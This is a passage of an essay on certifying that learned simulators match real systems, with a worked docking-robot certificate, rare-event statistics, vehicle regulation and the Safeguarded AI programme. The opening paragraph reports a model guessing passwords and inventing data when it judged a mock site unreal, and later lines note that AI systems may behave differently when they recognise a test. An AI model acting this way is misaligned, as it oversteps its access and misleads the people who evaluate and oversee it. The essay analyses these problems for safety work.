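Training on substitutes for real systems may encourage the mistake the models made in the incidents. In some of Mythos 5's training tasks with mock websites, the intended solution was unavailable, and the model guessed passwords or invented data, reasoning that the site was not real. This happened in about 0.025% of its training episodes. Anthropic suggests that models which spend much of their training in simulations may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. If so, moving more training offline could lead agents to mistake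 real systems for simulations more often, unless the training also teaches them to behave the same way in both.

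## What a certificate of fidelity would have to state

Suppose an engineer has trained a simulator of the docking robot on recordings and wants colleagues to use it in place of the robot. The certificate has to state which quantity agreed with real trials, how closely, in how many trials and with which policy in control, precisely enough that a sceptical colleague could repeat the test. Without these details, the claim that the simulator "agrees with real trials" would not help colleagues much.

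### A certificate for the docking robot

Let d_M and d_R be the distances of the simulated and the real robot from the dock. The engineer certifies, with 95% confidence, that

Pr( |d_M(t) − d_R(t)| ≤ 3 cm for every t from 0 to 10 seconds ) ≥ 0.99

This is (ε, δ)-conformance with ε = 3 cm and δ = 0.01. The rest of the certificate fixes what the probability refers to.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
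| Observed variables | Distance to the dock, from an overhead camera, 100 times a second |
| Policies | Docking policy version 7 only, choosing its own commands in both systems |
| Initial conditions | Start drawn at random from a marked area; battery at 20–100%; dry floor; 0 to 1,000 dockings since someone last aligned the dock |
| Distance | Largest difference at any one moment, with no shift in time |
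| Tolerance | ε = 3 cm, δ = 0.01 |
| Coupling | Both runs of a pair share the start, battery charge and dock position; all other randomness is independent |
| Confidence | 95%, by the Clopper–Pearson method |
| Sampling procedure | 299 new pairs, a number fixed in advance; no pair more than 2 cm apart at any sample; aborted runs count as failures |
| End of validity | Any change to the simulator, policy, wheels, floor or dock; 1,000 dockings without realignment; five pairs out of tolerance in a block of 100 during use |

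The test uses 2 cm so that the certificate can promise 3. By design, neither robot can exceed 1 m/s, so the gap between them changes by at most 2 m/s. No moment is more than 0.005 seconds from a sample, which leaves room for 1 cm of unrecorded growth. (The camera's own error is negligible here.)

Colleagues can now use the simulator for requirements that nobody had in mind during the test, but only with policy version 7. For example, if the simulated robot comes within 2 cm of the dock in 99.9% of runs, the real one comes within 5 cm in at least 98.9%. To cover ten named policies, the engineer could give each a tenth of the permitted error probability, which would require 528 failure-free pairs per policy, or 5,280 in total.

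### What a missing entry would hide

If the certificate did not list the observed variables, a colleague might assume that it covers collisions, even though the camera records only distance. The choice of instrument also affects the result. If the engineer had used the robot's own distance sensor, and it read 4 cm too low, a stop 7 cm from the dock would be recorded as 3 cm. If the simulator also predicted 3 cm, the test would find perfect agreement even though the prediction was off by 4 cm.

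Without the entry on policies, someone will train a new policy in the simulator and assume the certificate still holds. It may not, because training tends to produce policies that exploit the simulator's errors. The words "choosing its own commands" rule out replaying the real robot's commands, which would not show how the policy responds to simulated readings.

The 99% is an average over starting positions, so a simulator that is always wrong when the robot starts beside a metal rack can still pass if few runs start there. If a colleague's robot always starts beside that rack, the certified simulator would be wrong about every run. Only the list of initial conditions shows that the certificate doesn't cover that robot.

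A certificate that doesn't state a distance and a tolerance might say only "99% accurate". That could refer to the similarity of camera images, or to a tolerance of 15 cm, which is useless for a requirement of 5 cm.

Leaving out the coupling makes cheating easy. Suppose only 5% of simulated runs come close to a given real run. If the engineer makes 100 simulated runs for each real one and keeps the closest, 99.4% of the pairs will be close. These pairs are not a coupling, because the selected runs no longer have the simulator's distribution.

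A certificate could truthfully state "no failures observed" after ten pairs, but ten pairs without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 26%. For a learned simulator, the real runs must also be absent from the training data, because the simulator may reproduce only that data. The certificate should also state how many versions the engineer tested before this one, because if 20 bad versions each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

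A certificate with no end of validity seems to cover next year's wheels.

### The price of rare events

A mismatch in 1% of runs may be acceptable if the real robot only has to try docking again, but not if it crushes someone's hand in a run where the simulated robot docks normally. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each dock 20 times a day would have 200 such accidents a day at a rate of 1%, and one every 50 days at a rate of one in a million.

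For a small rate p, the engineer needs about 3/p failure-free pairs to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher.

| Highest acceptable rate | Real runs without a failure | Time for one robot at a minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 5.7 years |

If one pair fails, and the engineer planned for that in advance, the last figure rises to about 4.7 million. A simulator with a true failure rate of one in ten million, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3 million runs, and so of failing the test that allows none. The table counts runs of the real system, so a faster computer would not help.

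### Ways to need fewer real runs

The engineer can concentrate on the conditions where a mismatch is likely. Suppose the floor is wet in one run in 10,000, and harmful mismatches happen only on wet floors. After 299 failure-free pairs on a wet floor, the engineer can conclude that at most 1% of wet runs, and so at most one run in a million, contain a harmful mismatch. This reduces the number of pairs needed by a factor of 10,000, but nearly all of the reduction depends on the assumption that dry floors are safe. If harmful mismatches also happen on dry floors, the wet runs give no information about them, and establishing the same bound for dry floors takes 3 million dry runs. The engineer also has to know how often the floor is wet. If it is actually wet in one run in 1,000, the bound is ten times too low.

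Importance sampling is the general form of this idea. The engineer draws conditions x from a chosen distribution q instead of the natural distribution p, and weights each mismatch by p(x)/q(x). The weighted average is correct in expectation as long as q gives nonzero probability to every condition in which a mismatch can occur. In practice, a condition that nobody thought of gets almost no test runs, and the estimate is too low with no visible sign of the error. The simulator is little help in choosing q, because the mismatches that matter are the ones it does not predict.

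Engineers can also use knowledge of how the machine works. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fault trees, which break a failure down into the component failures that cause it. Suppose the robot can crush a hand only if its laser scanner and its bumper switch both fail. If each fails in at most one run in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in at most one run in a million. Showing that each failure rate is this low takes 3,688 failure-free tests of each component, with the permitted error split equally between them.

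Independence is a strong assumption. If dust disables both components together in one run in 1,000, each still meets its limit, but the risk of both failing is a thousand times higher than calculated. Checking for joint failures directly would again require the engineer to do 3 million runs.

The third possibility is to monitor the robot in use. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, includes run-time monitoring that checks whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model of the environment. For the docking robot, a monitor could stop the motors when the measured distance differs from the predicted one by more than 2 cm. The engineer would then have to show that the monitor almost always stops harmful mismatches in time, rather than that they almost never begin. This assumes that a measurable deviation comes before the harm and that stopping is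 safe. Monitoring doesn't help the delivery robot in front of the lift shaft, because the first deviation from the model is the fall.

Monitoring the fleet of 1,000 robots could also provide evidence that one robot would need years to collect, since the fleet completes 3 million dockings in 150 days. But the people who work near the robots would be exposed to the risk that the test was supposed to rule out. The last condition in the certificate uses monitoring more modestly, to detect when the certificate should be suspended. If 1% of pairs are out of tolerance, a block of 100 contains five or more only about 0.3% of the time, so such a block is a good reason for suspension.

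### When the environment changes after the test

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. The "probably" is needed because a vehicle with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of such a record. They add that the conclusion may stop holding if human drivers get used to autonomous vehicles and start to drive more aggressively around them. The vehicle's presence would then have changed how other people drive, even though the vehicle and the road stayed the same.

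The same can happen in a warehouse. Staff who learn that the robot always stops for them may begin to step in front of it, but a simulator trained on last year's recordings contains only cautious staff. A software agent that edits a company's internal documentation will later read its own edits. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that one should assume the conditions will shift, because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

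Slow physical effects are easier to handle. Suppose the robot steers by a stored map, and each docking pushes the dock back 0.01 mm. The dock moves only 3 mm over the 299 test runs, but after 5,000 dockings it has moved 5 cm, and the robot stops 5 cm short of it. A test that compares single runs cannot detect this, because the change within any one run is negligible.

The remedy is to treat the slow quantity as an initial condition, which is why the certificate lists the number of dockings since the last alignment. Before each pair of runs, the engineer picks a random number between 0 and 1,000, moves the dock by hand to where that many dockings would have pushed it, and starts both runs from there. The certificate then holds until wear exceeds the tested range.

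Nobody can set staff habits by hand to what they will be in a year. If the engineer could bound how much the distribution will change, a stricter calibration would allow for it, but I see no way to bound that change for habits that do not exist yet. For that part of the environment, a certificate can be valid only for a short time, and it needs a monitor.

### What regulators ask of simulators

Vehicle regulators already accept simulated tests as evidence. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how a manufacturer must show that its virtual tests of an automated driving system are credible. It covers several things that the docking certificate leaves out, such as the team's skills, checks for programming errors and estimates of numerical error. Its requirements compare with the certificate's entries as follows.

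| Certificate entry | What the EU framework requires |
|---|---|
| Observed variables and distance | The manufacturer chooses metrics, for example positions and speeds over time, detection rates or the moment of braking |
| Policies | No equivalent |
| Initial conditions | Validation scenarios that cover the intended operating conditions as far as possible |
| Tolerance | The manufacturer justifies it for the purpose of the test |
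| Coupling | No equivalent, but random models must allow an exact repeat of a run |
| Confidence | An estimate of the uncertainty in the results and suitable safety margins, with no set level |
| Sampling procedure | Documentation of the data, with no minimum number of runs |
| End of validity | Records that link all data to the version of the simulator that produced them |

The framework does not require a formal relation between traces. The manufacturer has to show that simulated and real data are statistically comparable. These data can include traces, such as positions over time, but the framework does not specify which pairs of traces should agree or how often. A manufacturer could submit a conformance test as its measure of agreement. It could also submit a correlation, which can be perfect even when every simulated success rate is 30 points too high. Much depends on the approval authority,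 which assesses the documents and may carry out its own physical tests.

One requirement is that the validation scenarios be sufficient to show that the simulator will perform "in the same manner" in other scenarios. No set of scenarios can show this without an assumption about how the simulator's error varies between scenarios.

The EU rules handle changes after approval better. Every year, the manufacturer has to show that the vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the safety performance assessed before they went on sale. This resembles a conformance test with the earlier assessment as the model, though the rules again don't define the conformance relation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit of 1,500 vehicles a year for automated valet parking and left the credibility framework unchanged. It requires a process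 for assessing planned changes to the area where such vehicles operate, but many of the changes that invalidate a simulator are unplanned.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria. One of the two regulations, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. According to a UN (2026) notification of 30 July, it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

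The approach relies on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Foretellix, which sells validation software, quotes the paragraphs on coverage in its post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Under these paragraphs, manufacturers must define metrics and targets for how well their tests cover the operating conditions, and assessors judge virtual, track and road tests together.

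Coverage describes which situations someone has tested, so a simulator could cover every situation and be wrong in all of them. The credibility criteria have to exclude that, but their details are still undecided. At a UN workshop in May 2026 on wider use of virtual testing, participants still needed to agree on points including uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*.

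The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on computer models in medical device submissions similarly ties the required evidence to how much a decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The manufacturer proposes and defends the measure of agreement. This guidance does not prescribe a relation between traces either.

### Safety guarantees that rest on a world model

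Some researchers want far more from a model than regulators do. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. They argue that testing the AI system alone cannot give high confidence, partly because a system might recognise the test and behave differently.

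The proof is about the model, and transferring it to the real world requires conformance between the two. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator, like the one in the certificate, is at level 1 of 5. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and probabilities. At level 4, the model is a formally verified "sound abstraction" of the laws of physics.

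A sound abstraction is a formal relation of the kind that the regulations lack. Suppose the abstract model records only which 1 cm interval the robot is in. Leaving probabilities aside, the model is sound if, whenever the laws of physics allow the robot to move from one position to another, the model allows a move between the corresponding intervals. This is the step-by-step counterpart of "for every real trace there is a model trace". But the relation holds between two pieces of mathematics, so the engineer cannot learn from it how worn this robot's wheels are. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a molecule whose toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

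They also raise the main objection to their proposal, which is that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough, even in principle. They give three replies.

The model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the step-by-step bound applies, and a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But ε still has to be established. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day. A 99% guarantee for a whole day requires an ε of about one in 86 million, and showing that by testing takes about 258 million steps without an error, or roughly 300 days. Testing whole days instead of individual steps would take just as long.

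Another reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I find this the weakest of the three replies. A plan needs a model that is accurate along one route, but a guarantee has to cover every route. In the corridor with 100 doors, knowing which door leads to the shaft today is enough to cause a fall. Certifying that no policy can cause one requires knowing about every door on every day. Even if an AI system contains an accurate model, that doesn't give an engineer a way to validate it.

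The remaining reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it matters for a certificate because a monitor can check explicit assumptions. But a barrier across the lift shaft relies on much weaker assumptions than a simulator that has to predict where the robot will drive.

Dalrymple and colleagues can accommodate this because their world model does not have to be precise. For people, they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities. An engineer might assume only that a warehouse worker can walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. That model is easy to test, since one recording of a worker running at 3 m/s would refute it, but it requires the robot to slow down whenever a worker could reach it. The objection is therefore strong against a detailed learned simulator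 of an open environment, but much weaker against a coarse model that deliberately allows more behaviours than really occur. The main disagreement is over whether a useful AI system could operate under such coarse models, and neither side has settled it by argument.

Moving the burden of proof from the AI system to the world model has one clear advantage. An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test, but a floor's friction is the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. The advantage disappears where the environment contains people or other agents.

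### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The largest attempt to build the tools for this proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aim included demonstrations in physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees, but the programme has since changed direction twice.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that he expected many of the needed abilities to arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools for modelling and proof. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the first priority. Ammann has taken over as director,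 and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is now funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The fidelity of the model is least in doubt in this area, because a chain of exact descriptions connects a program to the machine that runs it. Ammann cites an American precedent in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

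The agency's stated reasons for the change are the pace of AI progress, the urgency of cyber defence and the faster feedback in software. It still lists energy grids, medical devices and robots that operate among people as possible later applications, so the change is not an admission that nobody can validate models of the physical world. For complex scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that the goal may have to shift from correctness to consistency, which is a weaker aim than conformance. The first-round projects on physical applications, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end, and the whole programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.
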